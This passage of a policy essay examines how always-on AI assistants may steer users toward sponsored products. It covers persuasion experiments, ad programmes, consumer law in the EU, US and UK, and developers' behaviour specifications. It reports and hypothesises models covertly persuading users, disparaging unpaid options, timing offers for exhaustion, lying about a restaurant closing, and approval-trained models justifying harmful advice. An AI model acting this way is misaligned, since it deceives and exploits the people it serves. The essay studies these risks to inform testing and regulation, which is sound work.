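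The largest of these studies, *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), used a more realistic choice. Regular e-book readers, 2,012 in all, picked a book from a catalogue of 5,495, expecting to receive it. The researchers randomly chose one in five books to be sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page with the sponsored books near the top. The others talked to one of five leading models, under four sets of conditions.

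| How participants chose | Share who picked a sponsored book |
|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books placed first | 22.4% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books placed first but described neutrally | 26.8% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% |

Chance alone would have given about 20 per cent. The difference between the first two rows was small enough to be due to chance, so talking to a chatbot made little difference until it had instructions to persuade. The labels didn't significantly reduce the effect. Only 22.3 per cent of people who used the openly persuasive chatbot reported noticing any bias, and only 14.6 per cent of those who used the one that hid its aim did.

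The models did much of their persuading through their descriptions of unsponsored books, which were short and flat, with added caveats. Descriptions of sponsored books were 67 words longer on average. Disparaging or neglecting the alternatives predicted success in promoting a sponsored book better than praising it did. This is only a correlation, because the researchers didn't vary these tactics experimentally, but it suggests that testers should read what the assistant writes about the options it isn't promoting.

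It is less clear that the steering left people worse off. When Salvi and colleagues offered participants $1 in place of their book, similar shares of all five groups kept the book, between 30.3 and 38.7 per cent. After learning which books had sponsors, a net 5 per cent or so of each persuasion group switched to giving up their book. This measure could have missed a small loss, and choosing a free novel is a low-stakes decision. Still, the result makes it risky to define disloyalty by the damage it does. A tester can show that payment changed the advice much more easily than she can show that it left someone worse off.

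Users may be able to defend themselves against sponsored recommendations by asking for a comparison. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reran earlier experiments on these recommendations with twelve models and found that a short request for a comparison removed the effect of sponsorship in all of them, except when the sponsored product was harmful. This defence works less well against an ambient assistant, because it makes suggestions unprompted, and a user may not think to ask for a comparison when a dinner suggestion appears on her phone. A provider could include the comparison with the suggestion.

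An assistant can also steer people through the questions it asks. For example, if the restaurant that pays for promotion is also the fastest, asking "Are you in a hurry?" is more profitable than asking "What do you feel like eating?" *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) examines this kind of steering with a simulated shopping agent.

An assistant's suggestions may favour a seller without the provider's involvement. In October 2026, Wang and colleagues reported that outside sellers could steer an otherwise honest proactive assistant towards their own products. In the main experiment, simulated users accepted the seller's product more often in every combination of assistant environment and user model. No real people took part, so the size of the effect on them is unknown. Even a provider that takes no money from sellers still has to check whether they can influence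 its assistant.

### Who pays for the assistants

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026 and had expanded to Britain, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea by August. In *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI promises "answer independence", meaning that ads don't influence ChatGPT's answers. According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, separate systems choose the ads, partly by relevance and partly by advertisers' bids, and show them with a label below the answer. These systems can use a user's past chats and memories if personalised ads are on. Ads can appear on the Free and Go plans but not on Plus or Pro, so Plus subscribers who use dots, OpenAI's always-on agents, should see none.

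This separation makes sense for a chatbot, because the user has asked a question and would have received an answer anyway. An always-on assistant also decides whether to speak. If labelled ads appeared beside its offers, its provider would earn more when it made more offers, even if no advertiser changed their wording. A promise of independence would have to cover when and how often the assistant speaks, as well as fees on completed purchases, which aren't ads.

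OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026), updated in November, also rules out ads in conversations that show grief, loneliness, serious financial hardship or an unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT. That would keep ads out of many moments when people are easiest to exploit, although the examples don't include ordinary tiredness.

In March, OpenAI reported that the ads had no effect on its measures of consumer trust and that users rarely dismissed them. These results suggest that the ads don't annoy users much, but they provide little evidence about whether the ads steer users. In Salvi and colleagues' experiment, people who talked to a chatbot were more satisfied than those who used the search page, even when the chatbot was steering them.

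Google is moving in the same direction. *Google AI Mode is getting more ads* (Sood, 2026) reports that Google is extending ads in AI Mode, its conversational search, to ten more countries and to follow-up questions in the United States. Google promises to label the ads clearly. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google also plans to bring agents to Search and make money from them later. *Google Gemini, in arrivo la pubblicità basata sulle conversazioni* (Dosi, 2026) reports that a Google DeepMind job advertisement points to ads in Gemini based on users' conversations, but this is only evidence of a plan, which may change. Meta says that Muse carries no advertising.

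Always-on products carry less advertising than chatbots for now, but they will probably face growing pressure to carry more. *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026) explains part of the reason. A model that identifies a user's needs better can also match ads to her better, so the ads become more valuable as the assistant improves. But users also lose more when ads interfere with a good assistant, which gives companies some reason for restraint.

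### Switching the payment off

Privacy International's *Are AI Assistants built for us or to exploit us?* gives the hypothetical example of Layla, who signs up for a boxing class. Her assistant tells her, unasked, that she needs equipment by Monday and offers a few choices within her budget. She wonders whether the products are good or just advertised, but she runs short of time and buys them. Layla can't tell from the offer itself, but the provider can check by running the assistant on the same situation with and without the commercial tie.

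For version C, the tester simulates late evenings with the restaurant's payment switched on in one arm and off in the other, keeping the menus, prices and the woman's history the same. She records whether the assistant makes an offer, what it offers, when, in what order, and how it describes each option. These are invented results for 100 evenings in each arm:

| | Payment off | Payment on |
|---|---|---|
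| Evenings with a dinner offer | 70 | 79 |
| Offers that name the paid restaurant first | 3 | 74 |
| Median time of the offer | 8.05 pm | 8.05 pm |
| Average words about her usual restaurant | 24 | 7 |

Version C clearly fails. The payment determines which restaurant comes first, and the assistant has almost stopped describing the alternative. The payment may also be making the assistant speak more often, but a rise from 70 to 79 could easily be random variation. The tester would need about 360 evenings in each arm for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference that size. The extra offers in the commission example are therefore much harder to catch than a change of restaurant, and a test that always prompts the assistant for a dinner suggestion would miss them.

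The restaurant that pays the provider may also be cheaper and just as good. If so, the assistant should suggest it for those reasons, and will still suggest it when the payment is removed. The test penalises only payments that change the suggestion. If the restaurant gives the woman a discount, the tester should keep the discount in both versions of the test and remove only the provider's fee, since a lower price is a good reason to suggest a restaurant.

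It can be difficult to remove a payment's effect on an assistant. Deleting a line from the assistant's instructions works if the preference comes from that line, but the preference will remain if the provider trained the model on revenue. In that case, the tester can borrow a method from the experiments and randomly choose which restaurants pay, as Salvi and colleagues did with books. This has to happen before the provider trains the model. If the model then favours the paying restaurants, their quality can't explain the preference. This test is expensive, and a provider that doesn't want to run it could leave revenue out of training.

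Ordinary quality scores aren't enough to tell whose interests a suggestion serves. *Ads that Talk Back* (2024) found that instructing models to insert ads lowered their scores by only about 2 per cent on certain benchmarks. Outsiders also usually can't see the contracts or change the instructions. They could compare an ad-supported plan with a paid one, but the two plans may use different models. That is a good reason to require providers to run the test themselves and let an auditor repeat it.

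### Interests that no payment reveals

Even when nobody pays for a suggestion, the provider can gain from it. The provider may want people to spend more time with the assistant, renew their subscriptions, hand over more data or use its other products. Erickson accepts that companies will care about engagement but wants them to rank it below the user's interests. OpenAI's statement that it doesn't optimise for time spent in ChatGPT is useful, but an assistant could also make users dependent on it while taking up very little of their time.

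No single payment can be switched off here, so a tester has to look for situations where the provider's interest conflicts with the user's. One is a request that the assistant could meet by making itself less necessary. If the woman says she is tired of deciding about dinner every night, the assistant could offer to decide for her each evening, or it could help her plan a week of meals and then leave her alone. Another is a choice between the provider's own service and a rival's. The tester can give both the same price and features, swap the names, and see whether the assistant favors whichever one carries its provider's name.

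She can also check what happens when the user wants to leave. If the woman asks how to move her saved preferences to another company's assistant, the instructions should be as clear as those for importing them.

A user's dependence on an assistant doesn't by itself prove that the assistant is disloyal. People hire accountants so that they can stop thinking about tax, and someone with a failing memory may be glad to rely on an assistant for years. The woman may feel the same about dinner. But she should decide that herself, so the assistant should offer the weekly plan as readily as the nightly suggestion, even though the plan gives her fewer reasons to open the app.

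## What consumer law already forbids

AI assistants have no general duty of loyalty yet, but a provider that hides a payment or charges people without their agreement may already be breaking consumer law. Most of that law is older than chatbots, but it still applies to them because it regulates how businesses treat customers, whatever tools they use. Each legal test also has a threshold, which often decides the result when the matter is as small as a dinner suggestion.

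### The European Union's general test

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (2005) covers almost everything a business does to promote or sell something to consumers. The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a proposal to replace the directive, describes it as a general safety net. The directive applies before, during and after a sale, and it binds businesses outside the EU that target consumers there.

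A reviewer would begin with the directive's blacklist of practices that are always unfair. One item is "persistent and unwanted solicitations" by phone, email or other remote media. This might cover an assistant that keeps repeating a suggestion, even if the assistant hides nothing. Another item covers undisclosed paid placement in search results, but only when they answer a consumer's query. In version C of the evening-meal case, the woman didn't search for anything, so the provider could argue that this item doesn't apply.

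The reviewer would then look for a misleading omission. A business commits one if it leaves out information that the average consumer needs for an informed decision, and the omission is likely to change her decision. Hiding a message's commercial purpose counts if the context doesn't make it obvious. Version C almost certainly contains a misleading omission, because the woman has no way to tell from the message that it is an advertisement. If users accept less often when they learn of the payment, that would be good evidence that the omission affects their decisions.

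The influence has to affect a "transactional decision", the directive's term for a choice about whether, how and on what terms to buy, pay for or keep a product, or to use a contractual right. Deciding not to buy also counts. In 2013 the Court of Justice of the EU held that the term covers steps directly connected with a purchase, such as entering a shop. Opening the paid restaurant's menu would probably count too.

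If the reviewer finds no misleading omission, she should still check for aggressive practices, which include harassment, coercion and undue influence. Undue influence means exploiting a position of power over a consumer to put pressure on her in a way that significantly limits her ability to make an informed decision. This rule comes closest to covering version D, where the assistant waits until the woman is exhausted. Knowing when she is exhausted arguably gives the provider power over her, and the directive lists timing among the factors to consider. But one polite message puts little pressure on her. Another factor is whether the business knowingly exploits a misfortune or circumstance grave enough to impair the consumer's judgement, and a long day at work may not be grave enough.

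The Commission's 2021 guidance on the directive, which doesn't bind courts, is more helpful to her. One example it discusses as a form of undue influence is a business that identifies that a teenager is in a vulnerable mood because of events in his personal life, and uses this to send him emotional advertisements at a particular time. Version D does something similar, but to an adult in a less serious state, so a reviewer could reasonably decide either way.

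The directive also has a general clause that covers practices its other tests don't catch. A practice is unfair if it falls short of professional diligence (the skill and care that consumers can reasonably expect from an honest business) and is likely to materially distort the average consumer's economic behaviour. A provider might train its assistant on how often people accept its offers, and never check whether it has learned to make them when users are tired. Researchers have shown that this kind of training can teach a model to single out susceptible people, so failing to check could plausibly count as a lack of care.

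### The average consumer and the tired one

All these tests except the blacklist depend on a hypothetical average consumer. Lewis Silkin's *European Court considers cognitive bias when applying average consumer test* (2024) quotes the standard description of this person as "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect". Such a person reads notices and compares prices at any time of day. Behavioural researchers have long complained that few real people are like this.

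The Court of Justice responded to that complaint in *Compass Banca* (C-646/22), decided on 14 November 2024. An Italian lender had offered customers a personal loan and an unrelated insurance policy at the same time, and Italy's competition authority objected that customers might think they needed the insurance to get the loan. *Who is the average consumer?* (2024) notes that this was the first time the Court had elaborated on who the average consumer is.

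The Court accepted that cognitive biases can impair even the average consumer's decisions. But a risk of bias doesn't always mean that a practice materially distorts behaviour, according to the summary of the ruling in IPPT's *CJEU* (2025). Hinrichs and De Hert (2025), in *Case C-646/22 Compass Banca*, call this a cautious update of the standard. It must still be "duly established" that the practice distorted behaviour in the particular situation. Offering the loan and the insurance together was therefore not unfair in itself.

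To fail version D, a reviewer therefore needs evidence about this assistant and these offers, such as an experiment showing that its users accept the paid restaurant more often when they are exhausted. Research showing that tired people choose badly isn't enough on its own. The provider holds most of the evidence she needs.

The directive has a separate standard for vulnerable consumers. If a practice is likely to affect only a clearly identifiable group that is particularly vulnerable because of infirmity, age or credulity, and the business could reasonably foresee this, the reviewer judges the practice by its effect on an average member of that group. People who are tired after a long day are unlikely to form such a group. Here too, the 2021 guidance goes further than the text. It accepts that vulnerability can depend on context, and that when a practice is highly personalised, a reviewer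 may judge it from the perspective of the one person it targeted. That approach would suit ambient assistants well, because the reviewer could consider how a particular user responds when tired.

BEUC's *Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a checklist from the European consumer organisation, calls on lawmakers to update the definition of the average consumer, which would be more secure than relying on guidance.

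### The AI Act's higher threshold

The EU's AI Act prohibits some manipulative AI outright. Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* gives the starting date as 2 February 2025. A system breaks Article 5(1)(a) only if it meets all of these conditions:

1. It uses subliminal techniques that people can't consciously perceive, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
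2. Its objective or effect is to materially distort someone's behaviour by appreciably impairing her ability to make an informed decision.
3. She takes a decision that she would not otherwise have taken.
4. This causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to her, another person or a group.

Article 5(1)(b) covers systems that exploit a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It too applies only when the system materially distorts behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

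Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the Act's prohibition on manipulation applies even when nobody intended to manipulate anyone, so the word "purposefully" doesn't excuse an assistant that learned its tactics in training. Most philosophical accounts of manipulation can't cover unintended manipulation.

The closest example to an ambient assistant in the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) is a well-being chatbot meant to encourage healthy habits. The chatbot is illegal if it exploits users' individual vulnerabilities and gets them to exercise excessively without rest or water, when this could foreseeably cause a heart attack, even if its provider did not intend the harm. In contrast, the guidelines treat personalised recommendations as lawful persuasion when they rest on transparent algorithms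 and on preferences that users control.

None of the five dinner suggestions causes harm nearly as serious as a heart attack, so none of them breaks Article 5 on a single evening. Exhaustion probably isn't a vulnerability under Article 5(1)(b) either. The guidelines exclude loneliness because anyone may experience it and it isn't a specific social or economic situation, though they say Article 5(1)(a) may cover its exploitation. Heavy debt can count as a vulnerability. An assistant that pushed expensive credit on a user because its data showed she was behind on her rent would be much closer to breaking the law than one that pushed noodles for dinner.

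Article 25 of the Digital Services Act, another EU law, appears more promising because it prohibits online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate people, and it has no significant-harm threshold. But according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), it applies only to online platforms and excludes practices that the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive or EU data protection law already covers. These platforms distribute their users' content to the public, as social networks and marketplaces do, so Article 25 usually doesn't cover an assistant that talks privately to one person.

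### Deception and unfairness in the United States

The United States has no federal statute on manipulation. Its Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on deceptive and unfair practices instead.

Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement, a practice is deceptive if it involves a claim or omission that is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances and is material, meaning likely to affect what they choose or do. The FTC doesn't have to prove the business meant to deceive anyone. If a practice targets a particular group, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would understand it. Version C is deceptive by this test, since the payment would matter to many users and they have no reason to suspect it.

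A practice is unfair under the statute if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid, and that benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh. This may cover the timing in version D. In its 1980 policy statement, the FTC says it usually acts when a seller creates or takes advantage of an obstacle to people's free decisions. The woman's exhaustion, which the assistant deliberately waited for, looks like such an obstacle, though the provider would reply that she could easily have refused. A court seems unlikely to find the timing unfair over a $20 dinner without data on many users.

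California's privacy law contains one of the best-known definitions of a dark pattern, the usual name for a manipulative design. It covers interfaces designed or manipulated with the substantial effect of "subverting or impairing user autonomy, decisionmaking, or choice". Under the state's regulations, the designer's intent is a factor, but not the deciding one. The definition is broad enough to cover version D, but it applies mainly to whether consent to the use of personal data is valid. It would therefore help the woman much more if the assistant tricked her into sharing her sleep records than if it then used them to sell her dinner.

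The FTC's case against Amazon shows what regulators can do when a company charges people without their clear consent. The FTC sued in June 2023, alleging that Amazon had enrolled people in its Prime subscription without their informed consent and had knowingly made it hard to cancel. According to the complaint, cancelling online took four pages, six clicks and fifteen options. Amazon settled in September 2025 for $2.5 billion, without admitting wrongdoing. The settlement included a $1 billion civil penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds for an estimated 35 million people, an average of about $43 each. Amazon also had to give shoppers a clear button for declining Prime.

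Much of that case relied on a 2010 statute about online offers that treat a customer's silence as acceptance. The statute requires the seller to explain the terms clearly and get the customer's express informed consent before charging her. Version E also treats silence as acceptance. The woman's provider has a reasonable defence if she agreed in advance to this kind of order, but a notice on her phone is a poor substitute for that agreement.

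It may also matter who legally placed the order. Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026) describes an August 2026 appeal decision about Comet, Perplexity's shopping agent. The court held, on the evidence before it, that under the federal computer fraud law, the user who directs the agent is the one accessing Amazon's systems. That suggests courts may treat what an agent does on instructions as its user's act. But the case concerned access to computers, so it doesn't settle whether someone must pay for a meal she never asked for.

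### The United Kingdom

British law largely keeps the EU's tests. The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 replaced the regulations that had implemented the EU directive, and its rules on unfair practices took effect in April 2025. One difference from the directive matters for version D. Under the Act, people can be vulnerable because of their circumstances, as well as their age, health or credulity, so a provider would find it harder to argue that a tired person can't be vulnerable.

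The Competition and Markets Authority can now decide that a company has broken these rules and fine it up to 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover, without going to court first. Its March 2026 guidance on AI agents tells businesses that they are responsible for what their agents do, just as they are for what their employees do.

### The five versions under existing law

The table assumes that the woman is an ordinary adult, that dinner costs about $20, and that the assistant says nothing false.

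| Version | EU consumer law | EU AI Act, Article 5 | US FTC rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: her usual restaurant, with the reason | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| B: the same, without the reason | Probably passes, since she can guess the reason | Passes | Probably passes, since the reason is unlikely to be material |
| C: hidden payment | Fails as a misleading omission | Passes, because the harm is too small | Fails as deceptive |
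| D: hidden payment, timed for exhaustion | Fails for the hidden payment; the timing may be undue influence | Probably passes, because the harm is too small | Fails for the hidden payment; the timing may be unfair |
| E: orders unasked, five minutes to cancel | Depends on whether she agreed in advance | Passes | Depends on whether she agreed in advance |

The law is clearest about hidden payments and unauthorised charges, and much less certain about timing. Disclosing the payment in version D would remove the easiest objection, leaving the reviewer to prove undue influence or unfairness from the timing alone. Disclosure would also make version C mostly legal, but Salvi and colleagues' experiment with "Sponsored" labels suggests that version C might be no less persuasive as a result.

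Version E is uncertain partly because the provider, the restaurant and the woman may each say that someone else should pay. Under EU law, consumers generally don't have to pay for things they didn't order, but the restaurant did receive an order. *Agentic AI and consumer protection*, from the Brussels think tank CERRE, warns that existing rules give little guidance on who should bear the loss when an agent buys the wrong product.

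### What the tests miss

Six extra $20 dinners a year, as in the earlier example of automatic ordering, cost a user $120, which may not be a significant harm under the AI Act. Across a million users, the total is $120 million. The FTC can deal with this because, under its unfairness policy, a small harm to a large number of people may be substantial.

The AI Act is less clear on whether small losses can be added up to count as significant harm. A regulator could try, because the recitals, the explanatory text before the articles, mention harms that accumulate over time, and Article 5(1)(a) mentions harm to a group. But Article 5(1)(b) refers only to individuals. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive doesn't require significant harm, only that a practice is likely to change a decision. Even so, an authority with limited staff may not pursue a case over a few unwanted dinners.

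Consumer law is harder to apply to influence that doesn't lead to a purchase. But a companion app that uses guilt to stop people from saying goodbye may still affect a transactional decision. According to Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, interpretations of the directive have come to count continuing to use a service as such a decision, and the new proposal would write this into law.

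But the directive may not cover the assistant that lies about the restaurant closing to get the woman to cook. Although her decision not to order is transactional, the assistant isn't promoting or selling anything, so the lie may not be a commercial practice. The same problem arises if an assistant gradually turns her against a friend or a political party. The DSA Observatory (2026) wants to widen the directive to cover every influence, design and interaction that people encounter online. This would fill the gap, but it would also cover nearly everything an assistant does, so the rest of the test would have to distinguish manipulation from help.

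The effects may also be impossible for any one user to prove. Take the earlier example, in which disclosing the payment cuts acceptance of the paid restaurant from 70 to 45 per cent, and assume that disclosure never makes anyone more likely to accept. Then the chance that hiding the payment changed the decision of a particular woman who accepted is:

(0.70 − 0.45) / 0.70 ≈ 0.36

In an ordinary civil claim, she would usually have to show that the hidden payment more likely than not changed her decision. With only a 36 per cent chance that it did, she would lose, and so would everyone else in her position, even though the provider had changed a quarter of all users' decisions. Public authorities avoid this problem because both the EU directive and the FTC's deception test depend on a practice's likely effect on consumers in general. But authorities need the provider's data to assess that effect,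 so a duty to run the tests and keep the results would be more useful than another right to sue.

### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

The European Commission published its proposal for a Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026. As of December 2026 it isn't law. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, still have to agree on a text, and the act would apply 12 months after entering into force. It would turn the 2005 directive into a regulation that applies directly in every member state. It would also let the Commission itself fine companies up to 6 per cent of worldwide annual turnover for certain widespread infringements. Xinhua's *EU proposes stronger online consumer protections, direct fining powers* (2026) reports the Commission's estimate that the whole package could save consumers up to €13.7 billion a year.

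For ambient assistants, the biggest change is in Article 26, which covers software that can make contracts for consumers. Legal 500 explains that the definition includes software that reorders household supplies unprompted. When a consumer first uses such a system, she would have to choose whether to confirm every contract, none, or only those that meet criteria she sets, such as a maximum price. She could change her choice at any time. Version E would be allowed if she had chosen to let the assistant order dinners without confirmation.

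If the provider receives any payment for proposing a contract, or has a conflict of interest with the merchant, the assistant would have to disclose this and get her confirmation, whatever setting she had chosen. So an assistant funded by subscriptions could order dinner by itself, but one that earns a commission from the restaurant would have to ask every time. The rule is sensible because it gives providers a reason to avoid commissions and is fairly easy to test, but it doesn't stop a disclosed commission from affecting which restaurant the assistant suggests.

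Article 10 would prohibit online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. Its wording resembles that of Article 25 of the Digital Services Act, but it would apply to every business with an online interface, so it would cover assistants that aren't platforms. A reviewer could use it to challenge the timing in version D without having to find pressure or significant harm. She would still need to decide what "manipulate" means, and the philosophical disagreement over its meaning would arise again in court.

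The proposal is weaker on personalised influence than it might have been. It would prohibit advertising that uses profiling to target minors or uses sensitive data such as health information. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the Commission's preferred option in its impact assessment included a more general ban on personalised advertising that exploits people's vulnerabilities, but the article on advertising leaves it out. The new definition of a vulnerable consumer does extend beyond disability, age and credulity to any misfortune or circumstance "of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". Ordinary tiredness may not be grave enough, in which case this wording could protect the woman less than the 2021 guidance does.

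Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) argues in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* that the proposal leaves users with too much responsibility. She is a policy adviser at European Digital Rights, which campaigns for stronger protection. Her criticism seems fair for Article 26, which relies on people to choose a sensible setting on first use and then read disclosures. Someone who repeatedly confirms dinners will probably stop reading the disclosures.

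### A right not to be manipulated

In his 2025 book *Manipulation*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues for a more general protection, a right not to be manipulated. He understands manipulation as trickery that fails to respect a person's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice, so the right would cover some influences that involve no false statement.

Sunstein thinks this moral right has two independent justifications. Manipulation treats people as objects rather than agents who can decide for themselves. It also tends to make them worse off, because outsiders usually know less about their lives than they do. Turning this into a legal right is harder, and Sunstein recognises that a general ban could be vague and far too broad. He would start with the worst practices, especially those that take people's money without their real consent, which he compares to theft.

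The comparison to theft helps explain why the law should care about hidden charges and subscriptions that are nearly impossible to cancel. A business that gets $43 from someone by confusing her has taken it almost as surely as a pickpocket would. But the comparison works less well for assistants. In version D, the woman gets a dinner at a normal price, and it isn't obvious what the provider has stolen. The assistant that lies about the restaurant closing even saves her $20.

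A starting list of prohibited practices would also look much like the EU's existing blacklist, but the right could still give legislators and judges a principle for extending the list when companies invent new practices. Under the proposed Digital Fairness Act, the Commission could add digital practices to the blacklist without new legislation. Sibony and colleagues welcome this but want the power to cover offline practices too. Timing a sales offer for when someone is least able to refuse it would be a good candidate for the blacklist.

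In the United States, a broad right would also face free speech objections. The Constitution gives misleading advertising little protection, but it protects most other persuasion, including much that people would call manipulative. A law that let people sue over any influence that bypassed their deliberation could reach political speeches and charity appeals. Limiting the right to commercial dealings would reduce this problem, but the right would then not cover an assistant that turns someone against her friends.

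An individual right would not make manipulation much easier to prove, either. The woman with a 36 per cent chance of having been manipulated would have a stronger moral claim, but she would still lose her case for lack of proof. If legislators adopt Sunstein's proposal, they should let public authorities enforce the right on behalf of everyone an assistant has influenced, using experiments on groups of users as evidence.

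## Writing the boundary into a model's behaviour rules

The law sets a minimum, and regulators usually enforce it only after an assistant has reached the public. A developer can act earlier by writing a behaviour specification, which describes how its model should behave, and using it to train and evaluate the model. OpenAI calls its specification the Model Spec, and Anthropic calls its specification for Claude models a constitution. Both companies wrote mostly for conversations and assigned tasks, so anyone drafting rules for an ambient assistant can borrow from these documents but will need to add rules of their own.

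### What OpenAI's Model Spec covers

In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values, as it explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. One is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. This is close to the idea that influence should work through a person's reasons.

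The plainest statement about manipulation is in the older version of the Model Spec, from October 2025. There, OpenAI (2025) lists red lines for every deployment of its models and promises not to allow their use for "targeted or scaled exclusion, manipulation, for undermining human autonomy". Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared this version with the newer one and found these red lines unchanged. The promise doesn't define manipulation, so it doesn't depend on any particular criterion. A reader could also take "targeted or scaled" to mean organised campaigns, and doubt that the promise covers a single dinner suggestion.

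Other passages are easier to match to a criterion. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which introduced an earlier version, tells models to avoid "steering users with an agenda", a rule about whose interests the model serves. Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI's New Model Spec Update* describes a ban on developers presenting the AI as neutral while secretly pushing an agenda, which targets hidden influence, and a ban on steering people by selective emphasis or omission, which protects their reasoning. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) makes a loyalty commitment, stating that the company intends to optimise responses for the user's benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site".

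The Spec also has principles for one vulnerable group, users aged 13 to 17, set out in OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025). Age is easy to write into a rule because it changes slowly, but these principles don't help an adult who is temporarily vulnerable, such as someone exhausted on a particular evening.

In a new passage of the current Spec, the one most relevant to anticipation, OpenAI warns that a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" undermines human agency (quoted by Mowshowitz). The model may consider what the user would think after reflection and, for example, mention that she might regret sending an angry email. But it shouldn't treat its prediction of her decision as a decision she has already made. This resembles Tarsney's standard of what people would endorse with full information and time to think, except that OpenAI lets the model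 use that standard only to raise a point.

The Spec describes how OpenAI intends its models to behave, and OpenAI acknowledges that they don't yet fully follow it. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) points out that only use will show how well they follow it.

### What Anthropic asks of Claude

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) also accepts reliance on Claude that a person would "endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn to write it, but someone who has said she wants to improve should get help with that. The document says Claude should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, someone people return to because it does them good and not out of compulsion. Ruling out compulsion is a rule against exploiting a weakness.

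They also tell Claude to draw on what people have learned about being a good presence in someone's life. They write that people often see flattery, manipulation and fostering isolation as corrosive, and paternalism and moralising as disrespectful. This is close to Cohen's view that people recognise manipulation by its resemblance to clear cases. The instruction suits a model trained on a great deal of writing about human relationships, but it gives a tester little to measure.

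Anthropic says in its online introduction to *Claude's Constitution* that it wrote the document for its mainline, general-access models, and that some specialised models don't fully fit it. A company buying a model for an always-on assistant should therefore ask which rules the developer trained it on.

### Where rules for conversation run out

In a conversation, the request gives the model some idea of what the user wants. Askell and colleagues ask Claude to interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally. An ambient assistant deciding whether to suggest dinner has no request to interpret, only its own prediction of what the user wants.

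Askell and colleagues tell Claude that being unhelpful is never trivially "safe", which makes sense when someone has asked a question. But an always-on assistant that applied this principle to unprompted offers would interrupt people too often. Its specification should make silence the default and require a reason for speaking, except when there is danger.

An assistant can also steer people by what it doesn't mention. Suppose it mentions a restaurant every Tuesday and never mentions the food going off in the fridge. Each message may be accurate and complete, so a rule against selective omission within an answer wouldn't prevent this. The rule has to cover what the assistant chooses to bring up over several weeks.

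The choice of moment may fall outside the specification. OpenAI explains that the Spec describes the model, not the entire product, which also includes features such as memory. Suppose separate scheduling software waits until the woman is exhausted, then starts the model and prompts it to suggest dinner. The model could follow all its rules and the result would still be version D. So the provider has to apply the timing rule to whatever part of the product picks the moment.

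OpenAI's October revision added guidance on using memories and other context. In Mowshowitz's summary, the model should adjust to what it knows without overgeneralising or revealing private information, and should work the information in silently or naturally when possible. This suits a chat, where announcing every remembered fact would be tiresome. It becomes a problem in an unprompted offer because it produces version B, where the woman gets a suggestion without learning what prompted it.

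Askell and colleagues want Claude to consider the wellbeing of people in a conversation whom it doesn't represent, such as the other side in a negotiation. An ambient assistant also reads about people who never talk to it. If a friend whose marriage is ending writes to tell the woman, the assistant could use the message to remind the woman to call, or to sell her flowers. The friend agreed to neither, but would probably mind only the sales pitch. A drafter could let the assistant use what it learns about other people to help the user treat them well, but not to promote purchases.

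Finally, the operator, the company that builds a product on a developer's model, may have its own aims. Claude's constitution (Askell et al.) says Claude should generally follow an operator's unexplained restrictions if there is plausibly a legitimate business reason for them, such as an airline's instruction not to discuss the weather. An instruction not to mention cheaper restaurants has an obvious business reason too. Customers may expect a restaurant's own chatbot to follow it, because they know whose chatbot it is, but they may not expect the same of an assistant they think of as theirs. The constitution also gives users some protections that operators can't override, and a specification for personal assistants could make loyalty to the user one of them.

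### Rules, judgement and whose view counts

A drafter first has to decide how much to leave to the model's judgement. Askell and colleagues generally favour judgement, because rules often fail in situations nobody foresaw. They also worry that a model may learn the wrong lesson from a narrow rule. If Anthropic trained Claude always to recommend professional help, even when that didn't serve the person, Claude might learn to care more about covering itself than about meeting people's needs. But they think firm rules make sense when errors would do serious harm, when the model's judgement may not be robust enough, or when the lack of a firm commitment would give people a reason to manipulate the model.

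One bad dinner does little harm, but the second reason applies strongly here. Williams and colleagues found that a model trained on user approval almost always justified its harmful advice as for the user's own good, so asking it to use its judgement wouldn't have protected anyone. A version of the third reason also applies, because an operator that earns commissions will look for exceptions. This supports setting firm rules about payments, weak moments and spending, while leaving tone and the amount of explanation to the model's judgement.

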